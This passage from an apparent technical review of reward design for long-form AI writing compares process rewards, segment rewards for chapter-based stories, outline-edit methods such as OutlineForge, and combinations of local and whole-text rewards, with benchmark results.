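| Reinforcement learning, answer reward only | 82.22 | 0.660 |
| Reinforcement learning with process reward | 83.80 | 0.805 |

The process reward added 1.58 points on WritingBench and made the reasoning about 20% shorter. Ordinary reinforcement learning did not penalise pointless reflections as long as the final text was good. Reflection quality also rose, but this result is less informative because the model trained directly on the questions in the test that measured it. On DiscoX, a translation test, the process reward improved accuracy slightly but not fluency or appropriateness.

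Imitating good reflections had a larger effect than rewarding them. A model trained on the same final texts without the reasoning scored 76.70, while the model that also learned the reasoning scored 80.71. Imitation also helped SuperWriter more than preference training did.

The judge assesses each reflection separately, but the method combines the results into one reward for the whole response, so a good reflection among many bad ones gets a low reward. PPO can partly correct this because it trains a second model to predict the reward from each point in the text and uses the predictions to distribute credit. Even so, the experiment tests the value of judging the process more than the value of local rewards, while the experiment by Xu and colleagues does nearly the reverse.

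### Chapters, outlines and mixed rewards

Segment rewards also suit stories written chapter by chapter. Wan and Chen's main system needs no training, but they also used GRPO to train a 4-billion-parameter model for this task. The model writes eight versions of a chapter from the same context, which includes a plan for the chapter and a record of the story so far. Separate judges score each version's consistency with earlier chapters, its writing quality and the accuracy of the model's update to the record. The update score rewards work that mainly helps later chapters. In the bus report, a similar score could reward part two for recording the 60 buses correctly, even if the prose were dull.

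A step can also be an edit to an outline. *OutlineForge* (Bao, He and Yang, 2026) treats a scientific paper as the result of 200 to 300 small edits, such as adding a section, moving it or expanding its content. The model chooses each edit based on the current outline, which serves as the state. The outline is much shorter than a full prefix, and many different papers can pass through similar outlines, which is the kind of overlap that the theory of Jia and colleagues requires.

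On a task of writing scientific surveys, a fine-tuned model with 3.8 billion parameters reached an F1 score (which combines precision and recall) of 0.42 after 200 edits. SurveyForge and AutoSurvey, two systems that produce an outline in one pass, scored 0.31 and 0.27 with the same model. GPT-4o-mini, which had no special training, scored 0.35 with edits, compared with 0.29 and 0.21 with the one-pass systems. The advantage therefore comes at least partly from building the outline gradually. Bao and colleagues propose rewards for correctness, coherence and citations, but do not compare them with a reward for the finished paper.

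Two other methods combine local and whole-text rewards. *Internalizing Academic Writing Workflows for Introduction Generation via Struct-Aware Policy Learning* (2026) trains a model to draft and revise the introduction to a paper. The method scores each part of the outline and text separately, scores the whole introduction against a reference, and merges the two kinds of advantage for each token. *Dr.Credit* (2026) takes a similar approach with research agents. It rewards each tool call, such as a search, for the support it adds towards the criteria for the final report beyond what earlier steps supplied, and adds this to the usual outcome advantage.

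Combining local and whole-text rewards addresses the main weakness of purely local rewards. In the earlier example, the lively account of the depot gets the higher local reward, while the more useful table of buses gets the higher whole-text reward, which is much noisier. The table can get the higher weighted sum if the whole-text reward has enough weight, and the local reward still helps the model improve the wording of each part. The right weight depends on how strongly the parts of a text affect one another, so a set of product descriptions would need less weight on the whole-text reward than a novel.
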